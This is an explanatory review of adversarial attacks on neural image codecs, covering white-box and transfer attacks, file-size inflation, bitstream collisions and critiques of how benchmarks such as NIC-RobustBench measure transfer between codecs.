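# Black-box adversarial attacks on neural codecs: what transfers when the model is hidden

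## Neural codecs and the levels of access an attacker can have

A neural codec is a compressor and decompressor whose main transforms are trained neural networks. It does the same job as JPEG for photographs, or older standards for video and sound. Lu, Shi and Ma (2026) report in *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* that neural image codecs now beat even the still-picture modes of recent video standards on many public benchmarks. Neural image codecs already have an international standard, JPEG AI.

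Neural codecs, like other neural networks, are prone to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly to make the output badly wrong. An attacker who knows a codec's architecture and weights (the numbers fixed by training) can make changes to a photograph that are too small for a viewer to notice but that badly distort the decoded picture or make the compressed file several times larger. This is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the weights.

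When an attacker can't see inside the target codec, harmful changes made on another codec usually carry over well if the two belong to the same family, and weakly if they don't. A codec family is a group of codecs that share an architecture but differ in weights, bitrate setting or small components. The experiments behind this finding used public codecs that the researchers treated as unknown (a simulated black box), so they are only indirect evidence about closed codecs, which are in commercial use and have unpublished weights and architectures. There are also exceptions within a family. In *Transferable Learned Image Compression-Resistant Adversarial Perturbations*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked an image classifier placed behind a codec, and the attack lost most of its effect between distant bitrate settings of the same codec.

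### One picture through the codec

*Joint Autoregressive and Hierarchical Priors for Learned Image Compression* (Minnen, Ballé and Toderici, 2018) describes a codec whose encoder is a stack of four convolutional layers. Each layer computes each output from a small neighbourhood of its input, and halves the width and height. A photograph of 768 by 512 pixels, the size of the Kodak test images used in much of this research, therefore becomes a grid of 48 by 32 positions with 192 numbers at each. This array, called the latent, holds 294,912 numbers, a quarter as many as the colour values in the photograph.

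A quarter is a poor compression ratio, and most of the saving comes from the steps that follow. The codec rounds every latent value to the nearest integer, which permanently discards information. A lossless arithmetic coder then turns the integers into bits, using fewer bits for values that were easier to predict. The codec's entropy model makes these predictions by assigning a probability to each possible latent value. At 0.61 bits per pixel (bpp), one of the operating points that Minnen and colleagues tested, the file for this photograph would take about 30 kilobytes, or roughly 0.8 bits per latent value, compared with 1.18 megabytes uncompressed.

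The receiver uses the same entropy model to turn the bits back into integers. The decoder, which has four layers that each double the width and height, then turns the integers into a picture. This picture, called the reconstruction, resembles the original but does not match it exactly.

Engineers train all these parts together to minimise

$$R + \lambda D, \qquad R = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(\hat{y})\right], \qquad D = \mathbb{E}\left[d(x, \hat{x})\right].$$

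Here $x$ is the picture, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction, $\hat{y}$ the rounded latent and $p$ the probability that the entropy model gives it. $R$ is therefore the expected length of the file in bits. $D$ is the expected distortion, often the mean squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes distortion more, which gives higher quality but larger files. Developers have traditionally trained a separate network for each value of $\lambda$, so one design typically exists in six or eight versions with different weights. These versions are the most similar members of a codec family. Some newer codecs cover the whole range with one adjustable network.

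Training needs gradients, but rounding provides no useful gradient because a tiny change in a latent value almost always leaves the rounded value unchanged. *Variational image compression with a scale hyperprior* (Ballé, Minnen and colleagues, 2018) replaces rounding during training with added random noise between −½ and ½, then uses real rounding once the codec is trained. Attackers face the same problem and can use similar substitutes for rounding.

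### What each latent value costs

The simplest entropy model is factorized. It gives each latent value a probability distribution learned in training, independent of the other values and the same for every picture. This wastes bits because large latent values cluster around edges and textures, and a factorized model cannot use this clustering to predict them.

A hyperprior corrects this with side information. A second, smaller encoder summarises how widely the latent values spread in each part of the picture, and the codec stores that summary in the file. The receiver decodes the summary first, uses it to compute a standard deviation for every latent value, and then decodes the latent. Ballé and colleagues model each value with a bell curve centred on zero, while Minnen and colleagues let the centre vary as well.

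An autoregressive model, also called a context model, predicts each latent value from neighbours that the receiver has already decoded. Minnen and colleagues used a five-by-five window and combined these predictions with a hyperprior. This slows decoding, because the decoder has to work through the positions in sequence, but it improves compression considerably. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, a factorized codec needs 67.8% more bits than a common reference codec for the same quality, a hyperprior codec 30.1% more, and the combined design 10.6% more.

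All three models encode a value of probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. Suppose a hyperprior predicts a centre of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The probability of the integer 0 is the area under the bell curve from −½ to ½, about 0.68, so encoding it takes 0.55 bits. The probability of the integer 3 is the area from 2.5 to 3.5, about three in ten million, so encoding it takes nearly 22 bits. An attacker can therefore inflate the file by changing the input so that many latent values move to where the entropy model assigns low probability, even if the picture looks the same.

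### What an attacker may want

The attacker's obvious goal is to distort the output. Chen and Ma (2021) write this as an optimisation problem in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*. The attacker maximises the difference between the reconstructions of the altered and clean images, while keeping the altered image within a set distance $\epsilon$ of the clean one.

An attacker may also want to make the compressed file larger. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *MALICE*, study an attacker who wants to fill a device's storage or clog its connection with pictures that look ordinary but compress badly. A codec's resistance to distortion attacks doesn't reliably predict its resistance to file inflation. Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2025) found in *NIC-RobustBench* that the codec family of Minnen and colleagues held up well against one distortion attack but was the most vulnerable of all to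 file inflation.

Two different images can also compress to the same file. Madden, Dorje and Li (2025), in *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, start from an unrelated image and alter it until it compresses to exactly the same bits as a chosen target. This matters wherever a system hashes or signs the compressed file, because the hash or signature would match both images, and nobody could tell from it which one the signer had.

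The remaining goal is to cause an error in a model that runs on the codec's output. Many systems compress a camera image, send it to a server and run a classifier on the reconstruction. Sui and colleagues look for a change to the image that leaves it correctly classified before compression but misclassified after it.

In the first three cases, the attacker wants the codec itself to fail. In the last, the codec is often a channel that the attack must survive in order to fool something else. For example, *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) shapes a recording in the latent space of a neural codec so that its effect survives later lossy compression and reaches an audio language model. If a distortion attack fails on a new codec, that codec resisted it, but an attack through a channel can fail either because the codec removed the change or because the model behind it was not fooled by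 what came through. A single success rate does not distinguish between these two causes.

In all of this work, the attacker can alter only the input. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) makes this explicit in its threat model, where a trusted party handles compression, storage and transmission, so the attacker cannot tamper with the latent in transit.

### The attack with the weights in hand

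A white-box attack uses gradients, as training does, but instead of adjusting the weights to reduce the loss, it keeps them fixed and adjusts the picture to increase some measure of damage. For each colour value of each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the damage would rise if that value increased slightly. Standard deep-learning software computes the gradient by working backwards through the decoder, then the stand-in for rounding, then the encoder.

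The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) is the plainest version. In the form that Chen and Ma use, with $x^*$ for the altered picture and $\hat{x}^*$ for its reconstruction, each step is

$$x^*_{i+1} = x^*_i + \frac{\epsilon}{T}\,\mathrm{sgn}\!\left(\nabla \lVert \hat{x}^*_i - \hat{x} \rVert_2\right).$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so each step moves a pixel value up or down by $\epsilon/T$, and after $T$ steps (16 by default) no value has moved by more than $\epsilon$. Many small steps work better than one large one because the gradient is only accurate near the current picture and has to be recomputed as the picture changes. A common variant, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point near the original. The random start helps here because the two reconstructions are identical at the unaltered picture, so the gradient there gives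 no useful direction.

Chen and Ma's own method drops the sign function and runs an optimiser for 1,000 steps. At each step, the optimiser shrinks the change to the input if it exceeds the limit, and otherwise increases the difference between the two reconstructions.

For the other goals, the attacker uses a different measure of damage. Liu and colleagues use the entropy model's estimate of the file length, because the actual length changes in whole bits and they cannot take its gradient. After each step, they bring the total change back within the limit and clip the pixel values to the legal range. Madden and colleagues leave out rounding and entropy coding and move one picture's latent towards the other's. Once the two latents are close enough, rounding removes the remaining difference and the files match.

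These attacks normally compute a new change for each image. A universal perturbation is one fixed change meant to do damage when added to many different inputs, which would suit an attacker who has no time to compute a new one each time.

### From known weights to no contact

Every step above uses the weights. The table starts from there and goes down to an attacker who cannot even try the codec out.

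| What the attacker has | What that allows |
|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | Exact gradients of the target |
| Architecture only | Training a codec of the same design, or borrowing a public one |
| A guess at the codec family | Attacking one or more likely relatives |
| Queries that return the decoded output | Seeing the damage from each trial input |
| Queries that return only the file size | Searching for inputs that compress badly, with no view of the picture |
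| No contact at all | Preparing an input on another model and sending it once |

The full access assumed in the top row is more realistic than it looks. Codecs have to work across devices from many makers, so Chen and Ma expect a compression standard to be public and reproducible, and they therefore assume full access. *Fast Test-Time Refinement* justifies the same assumption with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is known. It also considers a "gray-box" attacker, who knows the codec but computes the attack without accounting for an added defence. The argument for full access is a good one for JPEG AI, but it is much weaker for a company that controls both ends of the connection and has no need to publish anything.

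The rows are only roughly ordered, because knowledge of the model and contact with it are separate. An attacker who has guessed the model's family and can also send queries is better off than one with only one of these advantages. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, distinguishes three things: whether the attacker can query the model before the final attempt, how much each reply reveals, and the amount and quality of relevant data the attacker starts with. Its extremes are a malware writer who has no way to run the victim's detector and an attacker who has an encrypted model on their own hardware and can query it without limit.

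A codec's reply to a query can be a decoded image, which for a Kodak photograph is more than a million numbers, or a single number such as the file size. Suya and colleagues divide query attacks into those that estimate the gradient from how the reply shifts under small trial changes and those that try random changes and keep the ones that help. Detailed replies do not guarantee that either kind will succeed. Bychkov and colleagues tried one standard attack of each kind, with 10,000 queries per image, and both did negligible damage.

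Papers use the term "black box" for different rows of the table. Liu and colleagues give their attacker no information about the architecture but allow unlimited queries. In the first black-box test by Sui and colleagues, which belongs in the second row, the attacker's codec has the same architecture as the hidden one and differs only in quality setting. Results from these two set-ups are not comparable.

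### Substitute models and transfer

An attacker without the weights can still compute gradients on a different model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, developed this into a general method against classifiers. The attacker sends the target a set of chosen inputs, records the labels it returns, and trains a substitute model on those pairs. They then run a white-box attack on the substitute and submit the results to the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it relies on the observation that inputs that mislead one model often mislead another trained for the same task.

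Papernot and colleagues measure transfer from a model $f$ to a model $f'$ by counting the inputs on which a change computed for $f$ also alters the answer of $f'$:

$$\Omega_X(f, f') = \left|\left\{\, x \in X : f'(x) \neq f'(x + \delta_x) \,\right\}\right|,$$

where $\delta_x$ is the change that the attacker computed on $f$ alone. They tested this on real closed products, and with 800 queries each they made classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabel 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs. Transfer was uneven all the same. On handwritten digits a decision tree misread between 47.20% and 89.29% of the altered images, depending on the type of model that had served as substitute, but a deep neural network only between 0.82% and 38.27%.

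Attackers of codecs often skip the queries, because public libraries such as CompressAI offer dozens of trained codecs, any of which can serve as a substitute. Liu and colleagues used a substitute less like the target, a small network they built to imitate ordinary JPEG. An attacker can also combine a substitute with queries to the target, or work on several substitutes at once in the hope that a change that harms all of them exploits a general weakness.

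Attacks may transfer less well between codecs than between classifiers. Classifiers trained on the same labels have to draw similar boundaries between the classes, and Suya and colleagues link successful transfer to that similarity. Codecs only have to return a picture close to the one they received, and nothing in the training objective makes them arrange their latents alike or amplify the same small patterns. A shared weakness probably has to come from something else. The obvious candidate is shared architecture, which is how Bychkov and colleagues explain the strong transfer they saw between bitrate settings of one codec.

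### Measuring the damage with ΔPSNR

A classifier's answer flips or it does not, but damage to a picture comes in degrees. The usual yardstick is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the closeness of two images in decibels, with higher values for closer images. For pixel values between 0 and 1 it equals $-10\log_{10}$ of the mean squared difference. Chen and Ma compare the change that went into the codec with the change that came out:

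$$\Delta\mathrm{PSNR} = \mathrm{PSNR}(x, x^*) - \mathrm{PSNR}(\hat{x}, \hat{x}^*) = 10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert \hat{x}^* - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x^* - x\rVert_2^2}.$$

By default, they limit the mean squared change to the input to 0.0001, or 40 dB. On a scale from 0 to 255, this is a typical shift of about 2.5 steps per value, which is hard to see. Their white-box attack reached an average ΔPSNR of 11.38 against the hyperprior codec of Ballé and colleagues, in the version trained on squared error. An input change at 40 dB therefore leaves the two reconstructions $40 - 11.38 = 28.62$ dB apart. The codec multiplied the squared error by $10^{1.138} \approx 13.7$, which raised the typical shift from 2.5 steps to about 9.5.

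A positive ΔPSNR means the codec amplified the change, and a negative one means the codec damped it. Both pictures in the second term have been through the codec, so the comparison excludes most of the ordinary compression loss. Chen and Ma found that codecs tend to suppress random noise, which gives noise a negative score, so noise is a better baseline for a transfer attack than zero. A transferred change that scores near zero has failed as an attack, but it may still have survived the codec better than noise of the same strength would.

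Bychkov and colleagues add a second measure, which is how much less faithfully the codec reproduces the attacked image than the original. This measure doesn't account for how visible the attack is, and they recommend it for services that must guarantee a minimum quality. When either measure uses PSNR, a faint haze everywhere and one ruined face can produce the same number, because PSNR averages over the whole picture. Neither measure detects an increase in file size. To measure that, Liu and colleagues divide the bits per pixel of the altered image by those of the original, so a value of 2 means the file is twice as large.

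## Image distortion attacks moved from one open codec to another

A distortion attack computed on one public codec usually does less harm on another. Researchers disagree about how much less, even when the two codecs are the same design at different bitrates. Chen and Ma found little transfer in the 2023 journal version of their paper, while Bychkov and colleagues found a good deal in the March 2026 version of their benchmark, NIC-RobustBench. The two groups used different codecs and attack objectives, which may explain most of the difference. All the target codecs had public weights, so both groups were simulating a black-box setting.

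### Chen and Ma's attack

Chen and Ma call their method the fast threshold-constrained distortion attack (FTDA). With $n$ for the change to the picture and $N$ for the number of pixels, it minimises

$$L(n) = \begin{cases} \lVert n \rVert_2^2 / N & \text{if } \lVert n \rVert_2^2 / N \ge \epsilon, \\ 1 - \lVert \hat{x} - \hat{x}^* \rVert_2^2 / N & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is the 1,000-step method already described, written as a single loss. Switching between the two cases keeps the search close to the limit $\epsilon$, so the change is about equally strong for every codec.

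An older method, the Carlini–Wagner attack, adds the two aims together and has to search for the right weight between them. In Chen and Ma's tests, it did slightly more damage than FTDA but took much longer. I-FGSM was fast but weaker, with a ΔPSNR between 8 and 9 on the hyperprior codec.

Chen and Ma ran FTDA against eight codecs on the 24 Kodak photographs. The table gives averages over six quality settings for seven of them. Some versions of the codecs were trained to minimise squared error and others to maximise MS-SSIM, a similarity measure that compares local structure at several scales.

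| Codec | Distinguishing feature | ΔPSNR, squared-error version | ΔPSNR, MS-SSIM version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballé2016 | Factorized entropy model | 14.03 | 20.55 |
| Ballé2018 | Hyperprior | 11.38 | 16.45 |
| Minnen | Hyperprior and context model | 10.39 | 14.96 |
| Cheng2020 | Residual blocks and attention | 18.27 | 13.98 |
| NLAIC | Non-local attention | 10.22 | 15.00 |
| Weixin2021 | NLAIC in fixed-point arithmetic | 11.54 | – |
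| InvCompress | Invertible core transform | 13.03 | – |

The eighth codec, HiFiC, which was trained with a second network meant to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs, scored 13.51. Every codec therefore amplified the change by at least 10 dB, and the worst multiplied its squared error by more than 100. The invertible core of InvCompress gave no protection, perhaps because the modules around it are not invertible. Damage also rose with bitrate. Chen and Ma attribute this to coarse rounding at low bitrates, which discards part of the attack along with the picture's fine detail.

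### Three transfer tests

Chen and Ma first tried their attacks across pictures, adding the change computed for one Kodak photograph, unaltered, to the others. The change made for photograph 7 did about as much damage to the others as to photograph 7. It apparently exploits something in the codec that has little to do with the picture, and Chen and Ma conclude that universal perturbations are possible. This doesn't help an attacker without the weights, though, because the change was computed and tested on the same codec.

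The second test moved attacks between six quality settings of the same hyperprior architecture. The third moved them between four designs: Ballé2016, Ballé2018, Minnen and Cheng2020. Chen and Ma judge the two tests together, calling transfer across models "relatively small". Because that includes transfer between quality settings, it is evidence against the idea that attacks pass freely within a codec family.

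The designs in the third test are also less varied than they look. Ballé2016, Ballé2018 and Minnen all use the same kind of encoder and decoder, built from convolutional layers and a normalisation step. They differ mainly in the entropy model, which has no direct effect on distortion because the coding that follows rounding is lossless. An attack moved from Ballé2016 to Ballé2018 therefore met the same kind of encoder and decoder with different weights. If that was enough to weaken the attack, a shared architecture does little to ensure that attacks transfer.

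Chen and Ma attribute the weak transfer to their method, which they did not design to transfer between models. This is plausible because the loss above refers to only one codec, and 1,000 optimisation steps could easily fit the attack to that codec's particular weights. But the attacks that Papernot and colleagues ran on commercial classifiers had no special term for transfer either, and they transferred well. Those attacks did use substitute models trained on the target's outputs, whereas Chen and Ma's source codecs had no such training. Determining whether the method or the codecs are responsible would require running an attack built for transfer on the same four designs.

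### When only the bitrate is unknown

Services adjust compression to the storage and bandwidth available, so an attacker may know the codec but not its bitrate setting. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) examine this case in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Image Compression Against Rate-Distortion Attacks*. They computed attacks for the fifth quality setting of the Minnen codec, then compressed the attacked pictures at its other settings. The attacks ranged from pure file inflation to pure distortion, with several mixtures. They were notably less effective at the other settings, which agrees with Chen and Ma.

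Wu and colleagues respond with an attack on all the settings at once. For setting $k$, the loss is $L^{(k)} = -\gamma_r R - \gamma_d D$, where $R$ is the bitrate, $D$ the distortion, and the two coefficients fix the attacker's priorities. The attack minimises the weighted sum

$$\sum_{k} w^{(k)} L^{(k)}, \qquad w^{(k)} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{L^{(k)}_{\text{init}}}{L^{(k)}}\right).$$

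The losses are negative and become more so as the damage grows, so the ratio of the initial loss to the current one starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the attack succeeds. The loss weights therefore favour the settings where the attack has made the least progress, and $\tau$ controls how sharply. The attack is still white-box because it needs the model weights for every setting. An attacker facing a hidden codec could use the same weighted sum over several public codecs instead.

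To locate the amplification, Wu and colleagues also measured how much the gap between clean and attacked signals grew at each layer. The main source was a decoder layer called inverse generalized divisive normalization. The encoder's version divides each value by a learned mix of the magnitudes at the same position, while the decoder's version multiplies instead, so it can enlarge an error. Ballé2016, Ballé2018 and Minnen all contain this layer, yet Chen and Ma saw little transfer among the designs they tested. A shared weak component may make several codecs fragile, but not to the same pattern.

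### The transfer matrix in NIC-RobustBench

Bychkov and colleagues tested a wider range of codecs in NIC-RobustBench, which holds ten designs in 47 variants, along with eight attacks, six objectives and nine defences. The computations took about 25,000 GPU-hours. Besides the older designs, the benchmark includes JPEG AI 7.1, the transformer hybrid LIC-TCM, and CDC, whose decoder is a diffusion model (a network that builds a picture by removing noise in steps). Most of the attacks are familiar, including I-FGSM, projected gradient descent (PGD) and FTDA. The others include SSAH, which puts its changes into high frequencies, and MADC, which follows the gradient but is designed to hold a measure of input quality steady.

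To measure transfer, Bychkov and colleagues computed attacks on one codec and fed the resulting pictures to another. Their results matrix has a column for each source and a row for each target. Several bitrates of the same codec have their own rows and columns. Each cell holds a ΔPSNR averaged over two sets of attack parameters.

Attacks transferred strongly between bitrates of the same codec, most clearly in CDC. Those made at a lower bitrate consistently stayed effective at higher ones. This is probably because an attack on a low-bitrate codec has to use coarse patterns that survive heavy compression, and those patterns also survive light compression. Fine patterns made for a high-bitrate codec may disappear at a low bitrate. An attacker who had to guess the bitrate would therefore do better to guess low.

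With JPEG AI, Bychkov and colleagues also saw some attacks transfer between designs, from a less stable codec to a more stable one. They take this as further evidence that transfer depends on architecture-specific features. Their reasoning is hard to follow, since an attack that works on two architectures would more naturally be evidence of features they share.

CDC is a doubtful example of transfer. When the attacker had CDC's weights, the average ΔPSNR was 9.1, 13.3 and 18.2 at the three settings tested, and every attack in the benchmark scored above zero at every setting. A codec that amplifies nearly any perturbation will have high numbers in its row of the matrix, whichever codec the attack was made on. The matrix would need a column for plain noise, at the same strength as the attacks, to show how much of the damage came from the source codec.

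Averaging over two parameter sets can also hide a successful attack. If one set reached +6 dB on the target and the other −6 dB, the cell would be zero, although a competent attacker would use the first set and succeed. Results in the benchmark vary this much. On the largest setting of QRes-VAE, another of its codecs, FTDA averaged 22.6 dB with a standard deviation of 12.1 dB, while PGD averaged −3.9 dB. Someone defending a codec needs to know the worst case as well as the typical transfer that a mean describes.

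### An objective that rewards erased noise

The objective behind the matrix raises a larger doubt. Chen and Ma maximise $\lVert \hat{x}^* - \hat{x} \rVert$, the distance between the attacked and clean reconstructions. For their transfer test, Bychkov and colleagues maximise $\lVert \hat{x}^* - x^* \rVert$, the distance between the attacked image and its own reconstruction. The second distance is large whenever the codec fails to reproduce its input, including when it removes the attack.

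Suppose a codec normally reproduces a picture at 35 dB, and an attacker adds a change at 30 dB that the codec erases completely. The receiver then sees the same picture as without the attack. If the change is unrelated to the codec's ordinary error, the two squared errors add up, and the reconstruction is 28.8 dB from the attacked picture. The codec's apparent fidelity has dropped by 6.2 dB, although the attack has achieved nothing. ΔPSNR handles this case correctly because it compares the reconstructions with and without the attack, which are identical here, so the score is far below zero.

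Many of the benchmark's white-box results are similar. With this objective, FTDA scored between −4.0 and −2.6 on four settings of the hyperprior codec, so the codec damped the change even though the attacker had the weights. With its original objective, Chen and Ma's FTDA averaged +11.38 on the same codec design. Bychkov and colleagues also ran their attacks with Chen and Ma's objective, which raised the average ΔVMAF on the hyperprior codec from 3.61 to 8.53. VMAF measures quality on a scale of 0 to 100 and is designed to match viewers' judgements.

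A separate white-box comparison supports this. In *Efficient Adversarial Attack and Training on Learned Image Compression*, Kurihara and Sun ran PGD with three objectives on factorized and hyperprior codecs at four quality settings. They scored the damage by combining the bitrate with the distortion relative to the original picture. The average score was 10.46 with Chen and Ma's objective, 9.57 with the distance from the original picture to the attacked reconstruction, and 3.33 with the benchmark's objective. Kurihara and Sun judge the benchmark's objective unsuitable for distortion attacks.

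The objective also affects what "strong transfer" means. An attack that has little effect on its source codec can score about the same on other codecs, because there is little effect to lose. Chen and Ma's attack had an effect of more than 10 dB on its source codec, so a steep drop on another codec is easy to see. The benchmark also includes fragile generative codecs, which raise the scores of attacks from any source. Chen and Ma's transfer test included no such codec.

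Both studies measure transfer with ΔPSNR, so the formula does not explain their disagreement, but neither sets a threshold for success. If ΔPSNR fell from 11 dB to 5 dB, Chen and Ma could reasonably call the transfer small, and Bychkov and colleagues could just as reasonably call the attack effective. Both studies found that some damage can carry over between codecs and that changing the codec matters. They leave open how much damage an attacker should expect to carry over when the attack is strong on the original codec and the target isn't unusually fragile.

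### JPEG AI

An earlier study by an overlapping group, *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues, 2024), focused on JPEG AI while the standard was still in development. Kovalev and colleagues attacked versions 4.1, 5.1 and 6.1, each of which has a high operation point, with a heavier decoder that uses attention, and a simpler, faster base operation point. They computed the attacks on the core network and then tested them on the complete codec, with its extra filters and colour corrections switched on. Even their white-box results therefore involve a small transfer from the core to the complete codec.

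Attacks passed readily between bitrates of the same JPEG AI version, again mainly from lower to higher, and to some extent between versions. For this test, Kovalev and colleagues used

$$\hat{\Delta} = Q(\hat{x}_s, \hat{x}_s^*) - Q(\hat{x}_t, \hat{x}_t^*),$$

where $Q$ is a quality score such as VMAF, $s$ marks reconstructions from the source codec and $t$ those from the target. A positive value means that the target came off worse than the source, and a negative value that it came off better. Zero is ambiguous, because an attack that ruins both codecs and an attack that harms neither get the same score. The measure also favours high-bitrate targets, which preserve more of any change, whether or not it is adversarial. Part of the low-to-high pattern may come from that.

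Kovalev and colleagues conclude that attacks can transfer to new and potentially proprietary versions of JPEG AI. They tested transfer between public versions of this developing standard, which resemble each other more than they would resemble an independent commercial codec.

They rate JPEG AI's own robustness as relatively high, with version 6.1 more robust than 5.1 and the base operation point more robust than the high one. The benchmark's results for version 7.1 are less clear-cut. In the table below, the settings run from the lowest bitrate to the highest, and the attacker has the weights. The middle column is an unweighted average of the benchmark's results, excluding the basic form of MADC. That attack scores at least 12.9 dB on every codec, while SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, hardly changes. Its changes to the input are probably so small that trivial differences in the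 output count as large amplification.

| JPEG AI 7.1 | ΔPSNR, all attacks | ΔPSNR, without basic MADC | ΔVMAF, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, setting 1 | 3.56 | −0.2 | 20.6 |
| Base, setting 2 | 2.47 | −1.3 | 13.8 |
| Base, setting 3 | 0.31 | −3.5 | 3.7 |
| Base, setting 4 | 0.83 | −2.0 | 0.8 |
| High, setting 1 | 3.33 | −0.4 | 16.9 |
| High, setting 2 | 1.39 | −2.5 | 8.6 |
| High, setting 3 | 1.03 | −2.4 | 3.8 |
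| High, setting 4 | 5.55 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Excluding basic MADC, JPEG AI damped the average change at every setting except the high operation point at its highest bitrate. There, one form of MADC reached 11.1 dB and FTDA only 0.4 dB. These attacks all used the objective that rewards erased noise, so the negative numbers may be due as much to weak attacks as to a robust codec.

The choice of measure also changes the ranking. The high operation point of JPEG AI 7.1 is the sixth most robust of the 13 codecs that Bychkov and colleagues compare by ΔVMAF, but the third most robust by their other measure, the loss of fidelity to the attacked picture. Kovalev and colleagues based their verdict on the second kind of measure, which they call Δ and credit to Chen and Ma, although Chen and Ma's formula is different. The base operation point does worse than the high one on both VMAF rankings, the reverse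 of what Kovalev and colleagues found for earlier versions. JPEG AI 7.1 ranks around the middle of the 13 codecs, far from CDC, whose average ΔVMAF is 40.1.

### Size and vulnerability

An attacker who cannot see a codec may still be able to guess that it is large. That might help, because Bychkov and colleagues found that larger codecs were more vulnerable. The Spearman correlation between parameter count and average attack strength was 0.724, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly. They suggest that more parameters create more pathways for an attack to exploit.

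Codec size is confounded with other factors, however. The largest codecs include the generative ones, and the smaller variants within a family tend to run at lower bitrates, where compression blurs the attack away. Related variants are also not independent observations, so the p-value that Bychkov and colleagues report ($p < 10^{-8}$) overstates the evidence. The two versions of Cheng2020 break the pattern. The version with added attention modules has an average ΔVMAF of 4.0, against 13.1 for the plainer version.

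Even a clear correlation between a codec's size and its vulnerability would be weak evidence about transfer, because it describes attacks computed on the target itself. A large network may severely amplify many patterns, but an attacker working from another codec has to find one of them without the target's gradients. A large substitute could also make transfer harder if it has many weaknesses that no other codec shares. To learn whether size matters for transfer, researchers would have to relate the results in a transfer matrix to the sizes of the source and target codecs, and account for how each target responds to plain noise.

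### Conventional codecs and newer attacks

In *Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested transfer from a neural codec to a conventional one. They computed a one-step gradient attack on the plainer version of Cheng2020, then encoded the resulting images with H.266, a video standard with hand-designed transforms. PSNR fell from 35.12 to 8.52 dB on the neural codec but only from 46 to 43.58 dB on H.266, so the distortion attack barely transferred. The H.266 file, however, grew from 0.66 to 2.4 bits per pixel.

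Zhu and colleagues explain that the added high-frequency noise takes many bits to encode. They compared only clean and attacked pictures, and ordinary noise of the same strength would also have enlarged the file. The increase therefore may not come from a weakness that H.266 shares with neural codecs.

Meanwhile, white-box attacks have become much harder to see. Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues (2025), in *T-MLA*, hide the change in a wavelet decomposition, which splits a picture into a coarse version and layers of finer detail. They alter each wavelet coefficient $w$ by

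$$\tilde{w} = \mathrm{sign}(w)\,\log\!\left(e^{|w|} + n\right) \approx w + \mathrm{sign}(w)\, n\, e^{-|w|}.$$

The factor $e^{-|w|}$ shrinks the change where the coefficient is large, usually at an edge or contour where a viewer might notice it. An optimiser then adjusts $n$, aiming to keep the attacked picture at 50 or 55 dB from the original, depending on the codec, while reducing the reconstruction to 25 dB. A further term keeps the changes sparse.

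On the plainer version of Cheng2020, the attacked pictures averaged 55.8 dB and their reconstructions 25.0 dB. An ordinary PGD attack lowered the reconstructions to 8.9 dB but changed the pictures far more, leaving them at 40.2 dB. Results for LIC-TCM were similar to those for Cheng2020. The attention version of Cheng2020 was more resistant, and the attack had to change the pictures more, to 49.1 dB, to bring the reconstructions down to the same level. Attacking one Kodak picture takes about 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU.

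Kalmykov and colleagues claim success only against codecs whose weights the attacker holds. They compute each attack for one codec and leave transfer and query versions to future work. At 55.8 dB, the attack typically changes a pixel value by about 0.4 of a step on the 0-to-255 scale, and the published algorithm does not round the attacked picture to whole steps. Saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file could therefore remove or alter much of the attack before it reaches a codec.

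## File-size attacks built on a JPEG-like substitute model

Attackers without access to a codec's weights have so far less than doubled its file sizes. In *MALICE* (2022; journal version 2023), Liu and colleagues made one codec's files 56 times larger on average when they had full access. When they instead built the attack on a small network that imitates JPEG, the largest growth for any codec was to 1.947 times the original size. They tested six codec designs at six quality settings each, and only simulated a black box, since all the codecs were public.

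The motive is denial of service, which means using up a resource so that its rightful users go without. Here the resource is the storage or bandwidth that the operator of a photo service or camera network has bought to handle files of the usual size.

### Entropy in place of file size

Liu and colleagues maximise the entropy model's estimate of the file length, which, unlike the true length, has a gradient. Zhu and colleagues, who later used the same kind of loss, note that entropy coders work efficiently enough for the estimate to match the real length well. For a codec with a hyperprior, the estimate in bits per pixel is

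$$R(x^*) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_i -\log_2 p(\hat{y}^*_i \mid \hat{z}^*) + \sum_j -\log_2 p(\hat{z}^*_j)\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels, $\hat{y}^*$ the rounded latent of the altered picture and $\hat{z}^*$ its rounded side information. A factorized codec has no side information, so only the first sum remains and its probabilities are fixed.

Because $\hat{z}^*$ appears in both sums, the attacker can inflate the file either by shifting latent values to ones the entropy model assigns low probability, or by corrupting the side information so that the model predicts poorly even for values that have barely changed. For example, a latent value of 0 with a predicted centre of 0 takes 0.55 bits to encode when the predicted standard deviation is 0.5, but about 5.6 bits if the attack raises that deviation to 20.

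### DCT-Net

For the black-box attack, Liu and colleagues built a substitute called DCT-Net. It follows the main steps of JPEG, which cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 cosine patterns, from flat to finely chequered. The weight of pattern $(u, v)$ in a block with pixel values $f_{mn}$ is

$$F_{uv} = \tfrac{1}{4}\, c_u c_v \sum_{m=0}^{7}\sum_{n=0}^{7} f_{mn} \cos\frac{(2m+1)u\pi}{16} \cos\frac{(2n+1)v\pi}{16},$$

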